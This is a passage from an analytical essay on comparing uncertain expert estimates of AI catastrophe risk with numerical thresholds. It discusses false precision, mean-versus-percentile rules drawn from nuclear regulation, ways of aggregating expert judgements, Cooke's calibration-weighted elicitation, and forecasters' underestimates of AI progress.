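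Bloomfield and Rushby do not offer their method as a way to certify an absolute level of risk. In the version they released in March 2026, the main criteria are still logical soundness and the search for objections. They use numbers as an additional tool, to compare the cost of more evidence with the confidence it would bring and to find the weak parts of a case. A developer could therefore follow the method faithfully and still have no figure that Bloomfield and Rushby would compare with a risk threshold.

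Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify a finished system at deployment. They point out that in aerospace, an engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. A case assembled at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. They also criticise the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues expanded, because it supports the claim of no risk from novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. If they are right, argument doubt for current AI safety cases is well above the 1% in the worked example, and a better formula for combining confidences would not reduce it.

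In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that time pressure and AI-generated documents can produce a coherent safety case that nobody properly understands. They also note the "massive increase in rigour and evidence" needed to move from everyday reliability to that of aviation. They propose that decision-makers who rely on a safety case state what they understand about the system and the argument, what they do not understand, and whether the gaps matter. They have designed tests of that understanding but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

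## Point estimates, ranges and false precision

Suppose a developer's expert panel estimates a model's annual risk of catastrophe at 0.7 in 10,000, just below a threshold of one in 10,000. That figure is a point estimate, a single number given for an uncertain quantity. If asked, the experts might add an uncertainty range, an interval said to contain the true value with a stated probability. The range might run from one in 10 million, far below the threshold, to one in 1,000, ten times the threshold. Someone then has to decide how to compare the range with the threshold, and that decision can determine whether the system passes.

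### The objection to precise figures

False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. Reporting a risk of 0.7 in 10,000 implies that the panel could distinguish it from 1.3 in 10,000. Observers would need about 300,000 system-years of records to tell those two rates apart by counting events, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. The panel has no such records and may be unable to distinguish 0.7 in 10,000 from 7 in 10,000.

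An unjustified digit usually does little harm because readers can ignore it, but when a threshold applies, that digit can decide whether a developer may release a system. An estimate of 0.7 times the limit passes and one of 1.3 times the limit fails, even though nobody can detect the difference between those two levels of risk. If a second, equally qualified panel would often differ from the first by a factor of ten, the result for any system near the limit depends largely on which panel the developer asked. The developer could also revise a doubtful assumption until the estimate fell below the limit, and no available evidence would show that the revision was wrong.

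Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call this practice pseudo-quantification and say that it launders speculation. They are concerned about governments acting on forecasts of human extinction, but the objection applies equally to a developer that uses a low forecast to justify releasing a model. If an estimate is too unreliable to justify a restriction, it is also too unreliable to show that a model is safe, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

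### Numbers, words and rounding

One reply is that a decision needs some number, since a regulator that permits a release accepts a level of risk whether or not anyone writes it down. This is a good reason to state a rough figure, but it does not justify the 0.7.

Another reply is that words hide the same uncertainty. *How much better can we get*, Tetlock's set of slides on forecasting, lists numerical ranges for everyday phrases. "It's a possibility" covers anything from 0.1% to 45%, and "risky" anything from 11% to 83%. If a developer described a risk as a possibility, nobody could tell whether it had met the threshold. Even 0.1%, the lowest value for "it's a possibility", is ten times the limit.

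There is also evidence that rounding discards information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and replaced them with coarser ones that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. They found that this consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be real, but that coarse scales throw away the beliefs of the best forecasters in particular. People who have to act on verbal estimates can also misunderstand them. Friedman and colleagues cite General Gray, who in 1977 still regretted not having insisted on figures in the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, because he thought others had misunderstood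 the Joint Chiefs' word "fair".

The tournament result probably does not extend to probabilities near one in 10,000. Jeffrey Friedman told the museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, but a tournament can only reward precision that affects scores. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If an event has a true probability of one in 10,000, a forecaster who says one in 100 does worse than one who gives the true probability by an average of only (0.01 − 0.0001)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.0001. Someone who says 60% when the truth is 50% does worse by 0.01, about a hundred times as much, for a far smaller relative error. Even 1,000 separate questions about one-in-10,000 events would have about a 90% chance of producing no event at all,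 in which case a forecaster who said zero every time would get the best score.

The case against very broad categories does carry over. A label for everything below 5% would cover risks below the threshold as well as risks up to 500 times the threshold. Experts therefore need to give numbers, but perhaps only to the nearest power of ten. At that resolution, 0.7 and 1.3 in 10,000 both round to one in 10,000, which is the threshold itself, so the estimate cannot show whether the risk is above or below it.

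### One estimate, several verdicts

An analyst can turn the panel's range into a full probability distribution by assuming a shape, commonly the lognormal for accident frequencies. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows the bell curve, which suits quantities people know only to within some factor. Suppose the panel's median for the annual frequency of catastrophe is one in 100,000 and its 95th percentile is one in 1,000, meaning there is a 95% chance that the true frequency is below one in 1,000. The 5th percentile is then one in 10 million, which gives the range in the opening example.

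The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation σ is therefore

σ = ln(0.001 / 0.00001) / 1.645 = 4.605 / 1.645 ≈ 2.80

The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, by a factor that depends only on σ:

mean = median × e<sup>σ²/2</sup> = 0.00001 × e<sup>3.92</sup> ≈ 0.0005

The threshold is ten times the median, which puts it ln(10) / 2.80 ≈ 0.82 standard deviations above the middle. If Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point, the chance that the true frequency exceeds the threshold is

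P(frequency > 0.0001) = 1 − Φ(0.82) ≈ 0.2

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report by NRC staff, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) analyze a reactor with the same median but a narrower range, from one in a million to one in 10,000. The table compares the two.

| Measure | AI panel | Reactor example, Siu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1 in 10,000, passes | 0.1 in 10,000, passes |
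| Mean | 5 in 10,000, fails | 0.27 in 10,000, passes |
| 90th percentile | 3.6 in 10,000, fails | 0.6 in 10,000, passes |
| 95th percentile | 10 in 10,000, fails | 1 in 10,000, exactly at the limit |
| Chance that the true frequency is above the limit | about 20% | 5% |

The AI panel holds the same beliefs in every row, but its median estimate of the risk is a tenth of the limit and its mean is five times the limit. A developer that reported only the median and a critic who reported only the mean would both be describing the panel accurately.

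The mean is so high because the lognormal gives a small probability to very high frequencies. Frequencies above one in 100 have only a 0.7% probability but contribute 63% of the mean. An analyst who found such frequencies implausible might cut the distribution off at one in 1,000 and rescale the rest, which would lower the mean to about 0.7 in 10,000, the figure the developer first reported. The system would then pass because of a judgement about the top 5% of the distribution, where the panel has the least evidence.

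The assumed shape of the distribution can also make the mean rise when experts become more optimistic. Suppose they lower the 5th percentile from one in 10 million to one in a billion and leave the 95th percentile unchanged. The median of the fitted lognormal falls tenfold, to one in a million, but its mean rises 13-fold, to about 7 in 1,000. The lognormal is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so stretching its lower tail also stretches its upper tail. This supports the false-precision objection, because the verdict on compliance can depend on a mathematically convenient shape that no expert chose.

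### Combining experts who disagree

In practice, the panel's members will disagree. Three experts might, for example, put the annual risk at one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 100. The method of combining their answers can change the verdict as well.

- The median is the middle answer, one in 100,000, and passes.
- The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, (10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−5</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup>)<sup>1/3</sup> = 10<sup>−4.33</sup>. This is about 0.5 in 10,000 and passes.
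- The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three, (0.000001 + 0.00001 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.0033. This is 33 in 10,000 and fails.

The choice between these methods should depend on why the experts disagree. The geometric mean makes sense if they are all estimating the same thing from similar evidence and each is wrong by a random factor, so that high and low errors tend to cancel. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of them is right and nobody knows which. A one in three chance that the risk is 1% is enough by itself to make the overall risk 33 in 10,000. Here the highest answer is 10,000 times the lowest, which looks more like disagreement about how AI could cause a catastrophe than random error. If so, the arithmetic mean is the better choice.

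Combining experts' estimates with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean can give one person a great deal of power. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000. With the arithmetic mean, one expert who says one in 100 can make the system fail on any panel of fewer than 100 people, even if everyone else says zero. With the geometric mean, one very confident optimist can make it pass. If two experts say one in 1,000 and a third says one in a billion, the result is one in 100,000, which passes even though two of the three think the risk is ten times the limit. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others say. A developer that chooses both the panel and the method after seeing the answers could get almost any result, so a regulator would need to fix both beforehand.

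One estimate of AI risk varies by a factor of about twelve depending on how survey answers are combined. For the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, 42 people answered survey questions about six steps from the invention of artificial general intelligence to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. The essay's preferred method is to draw one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results is 1.6%.

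The essay defends this result with an analogy. If a coin flip decided whether there were 10 billion alien civilisations or none, the average of 5 billion would describe neither possibility. That is a good reason to look at the whole distribution, and about half of the simulations give a risk below 3%. But the analogy does not support comparing the geometric mean with a risk threshold. If a coin flip decided whether a system's annual risk was zero or 2 in 10,000, the people exposed to it would face a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean would be zero. The essay concedes that it is debatable whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds.

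### Rules for comparing a range with a limit

American nuclear regulators use the mean. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces this to 1980, when the agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards proposed a first set of trial goals. The committee set limits on expected values, or means, because these reflect some of the uncertainty. The NRC's 1986 policy also adopted mean estimates. Siu and colleagues add that the mean is clearly defined, easy to compute and simple to compare with a criterion, and that formal decision theory recommends it under certain conditions. They acknowledge that it has no everyday intuitive meaning.

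The mean also suits a limit on catastrophes because, at frequencies this low, it is almost exactly the probability that someone with these beliefs should give to a catastrophe in the coming year. A regulator can also add the means for many systems to get the total expected number of catastrophes.

However, nuclear practice gives only limited support to using the mean as a test of compliance. The NRC treats its safety goals as "goals", not limits, and one of its main guides recommends means for an "initial comparison" with the agency's criteria. Nuclear ranges also tend to be narrower. Siu and colleagues note that the frequency of a particular accident sequence may be uncertain by several orders of magnitude, but the total across all of a plant's sequences has a much smaller spread. The range for an AI estimate that depends on one or two poorly understood paths to catastrophe would not narrow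 in the same way.

A system can also pass on the mean despite a substantial chance that it exceeds the limit. If the AI panel's median stays at one in 100,000 but the 95th percentile falls from 10 in 10,000 to 3.4 in 10,000, the mean falls to one in 10,000. That meets the limit, but there is still a 14% chance that the true frequency is higher. Narrowing the range is enough to pass, which is a particular concern if experts' ranges are already too narrow.

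An upper percentile directly addresses the chance of exceeding the limit. If the 95th percentile must be below one in 10,000, the panel has to be 95% sure that the system complies, the same level of confidence as in the counting test. According to Siu and colleagues, the NRC staff considered combining the mean with the 90th percentile for one of their guides but settled on the mean alone. Other proposals achieve something similar by leaving a margin. In 1981 Chauncy Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed a design target at least a thousand times stricter than the highest acceptable risk, to allow for uncertainty in the estimate. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger "margin of safety" for AI thresholds when the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

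A percentile ignores everything above it, so it can miss a small chance of exceeding the limit by a huge amount. Suppose that a panel is 96% sure that a system is harmless but gives a 4% chance to an annual risk of one in 10. The 95th percentile is zero, so the system passes, even though the mean is 4 in 1,000, forty times the limit. The mean, however, can fall below the limit even when there is a sizeable chance of exceeding it. The combined test that the NRC staff considered would catch both problems, and it would suit AI better than either measure alone.

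The strictest option is to require the whole range to lie below the limit. If the range is meant to contain the true value with 90% probability, with the remaining 10% split evenly between the two ends, this is the same as the 95th-percentile rule. It is stricter only if the range covers every value that anyone on the panel finds credible. With the three experts above, the developer would then fail because one of them said one in 100. This option suits someone who thinks the developer must convince every reasonable expert, but it gives each panel member a veto.

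### Ranges without a distribution

Calculating a mean requires a full distribution, but the AI panel supplied only a median of one in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of one in 1,000. The analyst assumed a lognormal shape. Without that assumption, the mean could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 500 in 10,000. The lowest mean comes from putting half of the probability at zero, 45% at one in 100,000 and 5% at one in 1,000. The highest comes from putting half at one in 100,000, 45% at one in 1,000 and 5% at certain catastrophe. The chance of being over the limit, about 20% under the lognormal, could be anything from 5% to 50%.

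The theory of imprecise probabilities, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book, allows a probability to be given as a range. It represents a person's beliefs with a set of distributions instead of one. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest values that any distribution in the set gives it. Walley explained these in terms of betting: the lower probability is the most the person would pay for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least for which they would sell one. At prices between the two, they would neither buy nor sell.

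A regulator could apply the theory by approving a system if the upper probability was below the limit and rejecting it if the lower probability was above the limit. If the limit lay between the two, the evidence would not be enough to decide. This is the case for the AI panel's answers, since the lower value of 0.5 in 10,000 is below the limit and the upper value is far above it. The range seems a more honest description of what the panel knows than a mean of 5 in 10,000.

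Imprecise probabilities still require difficult judgements. If the experts could rule out any annual risk above one in 100, the upper value would fall from 500 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000, but they would need a reason for choosing that cutoff. The ends of an interval are also exact numbers and can be falsely precise. If experts rule out only what they can disprove, the interval may become so wide that no obtainable evidence would bring its upper end below the limit.

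Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, proposes reporting a probability together with a judgement about the strength of the knowledge behind it. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and people understand the phenomena well enough to build accurate models. It is weak if the assumptions are drastic simplifications, data is missing, experts disagree, or the phenomena are poorly understood. A probability of one in 10,000 based on decades of records can therefore mean something very different from the same probability based on a guess.

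Aven has also suggested how to combine this judgement with a limit. The risk is unacceptable if the estimate is above the limit, and acceptable if the estimate is below it and knowledge is strong. If the estimate is only slightly or moderately below the limit and knowledge is not strong, the risk is unacceptable and the operator has to reduce it. Even a large margin does little to make the risk acceptable if knowledge is weak. On this approach, a regulator could reject an estimate of 0.7 in 10,000 without working out whether the true figure was 0.7 or 1.3, because the margin is small and knowledge about AI catastrophes is weak by nearly every criterion.

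This deals well with the false-precision objection, since the outcome no longer depends on a spurious digit. Its main disadvantage is that people can dispute what counts as "strong" or "weak" knowledge. A developer could call its knowledge moderate, and a regulator would have no measurement to prove otherwise. Someone might also object that a wide distribution already expresses weak knowledge. Aven answers that the distribution itself rests on assumptions that may be false, which is close to the problem of argument doubt.

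### When the range includes the limit

Even when an estimate is based on actual accidents, its uncertainty range can include the risk limit. George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, presented an estimate based on one core-damage accident in 3,839 American reactor-years. The mean was 2.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the 5th-to-95th percentile range was 0.14 to 7.8 in 10,000, which includes the benchmark of one in 10,000. Apostolakis rejected the estimate because it treats all reactors as interchangeable, even though major changes followed the accident. Applied to the four assassinations of American presidents in 211 years, the same method would give a modern president a 1.9% annual risk of assassination.

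If the burden of proof is on the developer, a range that extends both above and below the threshold should be treated as not showing compliance. This has the same immediate effect as a failure, but the developer may be able to settle the question with better evidence or a safer system.

If safeguards lowered every frequency in the AI panel's distribution by the same factor, they would have to cut the risk fivefold to bring the mean down to the limit and tenfold to bring the 95th percentile down to it. If the panel instead updated its beliefs after 400 comparable system-years without a catastrophe, the mean would fall from 5 to about 0.9 in 10,000, because the very high frequencies that account for most of it would have become unlikely. The chance that the frequency is over the limit would fall only from about 20% to 16%. A regulator that looked only at the mean would then approve the system,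 even though the 95th percentile would still be over the limit.

Koessler and colleagues also suggest consequences short of a ban. If an estimate crosses a threshold, the company might have to carry out further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. These are reasonable uses of an uncertain estimate, since a false alarm does much less harm than it would if the decision rested on the threshold alone. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's trade association, gave similar advice in 1981, when it said that qualitative judgement must supplement numerical goals, especially in borderline cases. Five years later, the NRC's advisory committee complained that it still saw no appropriate guidance on using uncertainties in decisions.

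In June 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), the conclusions of an expert meeting on this problem. The paper recommends numerical estimates where modelling is possible, and suggests cybersecurity as a promising area because it has established methods and many reported incidents. For borderline cases, it proposes safety buffers proportional to the measurement error, so that a system near a boundary is not placed in too low a risk category. If the AI panel's error is taken to be the factor of 100 between its median and its 95th percentile, a full buffer would require a median of one in a million instead of one in 10,000, which is equivalent to the 95th-percentile rule.

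Caputo and colleagues advise against relying on numerical estimates when the error bars are unacceptably large. They recommend that risk managers instead choose a set of representative scenarios and trace how each could lead to harm. The highest risk tier would correspond to a scenario happening in full, and lower tiers to parts of it happening. If that is also impossible, risk managers would rely on capabilities. Caputo and colleagues do not specify how large error bars must be to count as unacceptable, but a range like the AI panel's, which spans a factor of 10,000 and includes the limit, would probably qualify.

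There is no agreed alternative to numerical estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on the state of the art, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use it. They describe one framework that sorts risks into bands and records the assumptions and uncertainty behind each, instead of calculating point probabilities. Bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 0.7, but a band that includes the limit cannot show compliance, and if the limit falls between two bands, a small change in judgement can still reverse the finding. Scenarios avoid this problem only because they do not give an annual probability. They may be a better basis for deciding whether to release a model, but a developer that relies on them is no longer claiming to have shown that the risk is below one in 10,000.

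## How accurate experts are on questions with known answers

Every rule for comparing an uncertainty range with a limit assumes that the experts' ranges are about the right width. Across many quantities, about nine in ten of an expert's 90% ranges should contain the true value, but often far fewer do. In a reliability assessment for the Australian Department of Defence, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time. If half of the misses were at each end, the true value was above the expert's 95th percentile 32% of the time, instead of 5%. If a panel with the same degree of overconfidence put its 95th percentile exactly at the limit, the system would still have about a one in three chance of exceeding it.

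With no AI catastrophes to check against, researchers can only test experts on other questions and judge how far the results carry over.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a form of structured expert elicitation that includes a test of the experts. He named it the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests that hypothesis as in classical statistics.

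The organisers first write seed questions, usually ten or more, whose answers they know or will soon know but the experts do not. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel on food-borne illness, in which experts had to say how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016 were positive for Salmonella (the answer was 200). Seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their scores on these do not predict their performance in their field.

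For each question, an expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The statistical accuracy score measures how far the actual shares differ from these. If N is the number of seed questions, s<sub>i</sub> the share of true values in interval i, and p<sub>i</sub> the share that should be there, the organisers calculate

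2N × Σ s<sub>i</sub> ln(s<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>)

When an accurate expert answers many independent questions, this quantity follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a higher score is better.

Suppose four of ten true values fall outside an expert's ranges, and the other six fall evenly on either side of the median. If two of the four are below the 5th percentile and two are above the 95th, the formula gives 6.2 and the score is 0.10. If all four are above the 95th percentile, the formula gives 11.8 and the score is 0.008. The score is therefore lower for experts who consistently guess too low or too high, as well as for those whose ranges are too narrow.

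An expert could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an informativeness score. It measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are compared with a background distribution, usually one spread evenly over all the values the panel considered. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the range. How concentrated the probabilities are doesn't depend on the true answers.

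The organisers multiply each expert's accuracy and informativeness scores to get the expert's weight, and give no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. The panel's answer to each question of interest is a weighted average of the experts' distributions. Within a panel, informativeness typically varies by a factor of about three and accuracy by several orders of magnitude, so experts cannot make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

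The experts' weights can be very uneven. Colson and Cooke describe a study of what invasive species cost the American Great Lakes, in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions. Their accuracy scores ranged from less than one in 100 million to 0.45, and only two of the nine received any weight. The weighted panel scored 0.93 for accuracy. With equal weights, the panel scored 0.04, and its 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

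### What the Delft data show

Cooke and others have used the model since the 1980s and published the results. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) contains data from 45 panels on subjects including nuclear safety, volcanoes and banking. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that there are now data from 107 panels, with an average of 11 experts and 14 seed questions each.

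Most individual experts do badly. Across 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. If all 320 had been accurate, about 304 would be expected to score that high. Roughly a third scored below 0.0001, which bad luck is very unlikely to explain. Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts, and about three-quarters still failed to score above 0.05. These papers do not report how often the 90% ranges contained the true value across all experts, so they do not show how much too narrow the ranges are.

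A regulator could not easily have picked out the good experts in advance. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication records, but not performance. A developer also could not rely on its experts' agreement as evidence that they were right. Cooke's 2025 analysis of 40 panels found that experts whose ranges contained or missed the true answer on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to be more accurate if the panel as a whole was accurate, and less accurate if it was not.

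Panels are much more accurate than their individual members. The equally weighted panel had an accuracy score above 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies. When experts disagree, averaging their distributions produces a wide distribution, which offsets much of their individual overconfidence.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested whether weighting experts by performance works better than weighting them equally. It calculated the weights from about 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the panel on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split of that size. The performance-weighted panel had a better combined score than the equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Its combined score was on average 1.44 times as high, compared with 3.36 times when the same questions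 were used to set the weights and to test them. In the larger set of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting did better in 42.

This gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, accuracy scores averaged 0.43 for the weighted panels and 0.54 for the equally weighted panels. A perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5, so both did well. Weighting can therefore narrow a range until it no longer includes the risk threshold, with a small loss of accuracy. It does not make the range more trustworthy, and a regulator worried mainly about overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

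### Objections to the method

One complaint is that the evidence for Cooke's model is circular. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the early comparisons judged the weighting of experts by the same formula that sets the weights, and on the same seed questions. Cross-validation avoids testing the weights on the questions used to set them, but it still uses Cooke's own scores.

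Tests with other measures had mixed results. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of 75 million predictions on held-out questions, in which the weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's 74% of the time. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used the logarithmic score, which rewards a high probability density at the true value, and found that a different way of combining experts' judgments outscored the classical model in most cases. That method outscored equal weights and a randomly chosen expert by wider margins than it did the classical model.

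That comparison left out one seed question at a time, a procedure that Colson and Cooke consider biased against weighting. Suppose that two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin then lands heads and tails equally often. The experts did equally well, so they get equal weight and the panel's combined probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst holds out one tail as a test, the first expert gets four times the second's weight on the remaining tosses, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. If the analyst holds out a head instead, the combined probability of heads falls to 32%. The objection is fair, but it does not establish that the classical model would win a fairer test.

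Experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others in the same sitting. Cooke and colleagues found this when they tested the suggestion that differences between experts are mostly luck, in which case weighting them would make no sense. For each of 49 panels, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, only two or three real panels should have had an average accuracy above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. It is much harder to check whether the same experts also do well on the questions of real interest, because organisers usually ask those questions when nobody can observe the answers. Observations later became available for only two of the first 45 studies, and for none of the 33 that followed.

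Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, criticizes the accuracy score for assuming that questions are independent, when seed questions often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. One surprise that affects all of these questions can then make a good expert look bad on every one. In simulations, the test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Some of the experts who failed in the Delft data may therefore have been better than their scores suggest. Calleo also estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

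Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that even ten fully independent questions reveal only large differences between experts. On average, only 0.5 of the ten true values should fall above an accurate expert's ranges, and 0.5 below. Cooke defends the number as a compromise that avoids overburdening the experts, and the differences within panels are usually large enough to detect. But ten questions are almost useless for checking the far end of a distribution.

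### Testing forecasts of very unlikely events

Calibration is better in forecasting tournaments, which ask for probabilities of events instead of ranges for quantities. In one multi-year geopolitical tournament, forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Training and teamwork together reduced this gap to about 1 point. People can evidently learn to give well-calibrated probabilities for ordinary political events.

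An error of one percentage point is small if the true probability is 40%, but it is 100 times a risk limit of one in 10,000. Overconfidence in the tournament was also worst among the most confident forecasts, which resemble claims of very low risk.

Common measures of calibration can hide errors of this kind. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked panels of language models, in place of human experts, to predict how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For the two most capable models, the average calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. Lorenz and Fritz calculated this error by sorting the predictions into ten groups, each ten points wide, so a prediction of one in 10,000 would go into the same group as one of 9%. The panels' uncertainty ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, though Lorenz and Fritz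 caution against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals.

Testing very small probabilities directly takes many questions. Suppose an expert gives a probability of one in 10,000 to each of many unrelated events, and none of them happens. To exclude a true rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the organisers need about 3/p questions, by the same arithmetic as for system-years without a catastrophe. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 questions.

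| True rate to exclude | Independent questions needed, if no event happens | Equivalent number of panels with 14 seed questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 60 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 214 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2,140 |

It takes about 3,000 resolved questions just to exclude a true rate ten times higher than the expert claimed. The 107 panels in Cooke's data have about 1,500 seed questions in total. Those questions went to hundreds of different experts and were mostly about quantities, not rare events. If rare-event questions overlapped as much as the seed questions in Calleo's three studies, the requirement would rise to about 4,800.

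Organisers could partly avoid the problem by asking experts to estimate small frequencies that somebody has already measured. The ground beef question is an example, with a true rate of 1.8%. The 48 experts' median answers averaged 533 positive samples, or 4.7%, nearly three times the true rate. Combining their full distributions gave a median close to the true value. Errors can be much larger when the true value is very small. In Cooke's 2025 data, the average of one panel's medians was wrong by eight orders of magnitude.

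Questions with known answers would be useful on any panel on AI risk, because they would show whether an expert can tell one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. But they exist only for events that happen often enough to be counted, and experts may know the records or have seen similar ones. An expert on reactor parts can use years of maintenance data to estimate how often valves fail, but no comparable data exist for an AI system helping someone carry out a biological attack.

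Seed questions therefore test how well experts judge ordinary quantities in their field, not how accurate they are at the threshold. Cooke describes the tails of experts' distributions as "poorly constrained" and chose a measure of informativeness that is insensitive to them. Colson and Cooke add that there may be no predictive expertise to find where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. That applies to most AI misuse scenarios.

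The tests are still useful because they can reveal unreliable experts. If an expert's 90% ranges miss half the true values on questions about current AI systems, a regulator has good reason to distrust the same expert's estimate of a one in 10,000 risk. Lorenz and Fritz similarly treat their language models' calibration on checkable questions as necessary for any reliable estimator, but not as proof that its other estimates are right.

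### Question wording and response scales

An expert's answer also depends on how the organisers ask the question. *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* cites an experiment by Budescu and Du in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. One explanation is that people adjust the width of their ranges too little when the requested confidence changes.

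Correcting for overconfidence could reverse a finding of compliance. Suppose an expert gives a 90% range of one in a million to one in 10,000 for the annual risk of catastrophe, with a median of one in 100,000. The 95th percentile is then one in 10,000, which just meets a limit of one in 10,000. If the range is really a 70% range, the 95th percentile of the corresponding lognormal distribution is about 4 in 10,000, and the system exceeds the limit. Asking experts for 70% ranges and extending them might give better results, but the analyst would then have to choose the shape of the tail.

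Ambiguous wording can matter as much as the requested confidence level. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a human panel's study of AI-assisted ransomware, and the models' estimates differed systematically from the panel's. They traced the gap to an ambiguity about what the panellists should take as given. When they clarified the instructions and ran the study again, the estimates became consistent. Human experts can misread a question in the same way, and a risk model with dozens of conditional probabilities gives them many opportunities.

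A response scale of whole percentages is too coarse for small probabilities. The lowest answer above zero is 1%, which is a hundred times a limit of one in 10,000. An expert who believes the risk is one in 50,000 has to either give an answer 500 times too high or call the catastrophe impossible. Experts do give answers below 1% when the form allows it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow.

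A "1 in X" scale removes the lower bound, since an expert can make an estimate ten times smaller by adding a zero. However, it may also lead experts to think that very small answers are normal, especially if the form gives examples such as one in a million. A developer that could choose the scale would have some influence over the result. To prevent this, a regulator could fix the scale in advance and randomly assign some experts to a different one. If the two groups' answers differed by a factor of ten for no other apparent reason, the panel's answer would be uncertain by at least that much, whatever ranges the experts gave.

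### Scored forecasts of AI progress

The most relevant test so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", who have strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers.

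Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities that they gave to what later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
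| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

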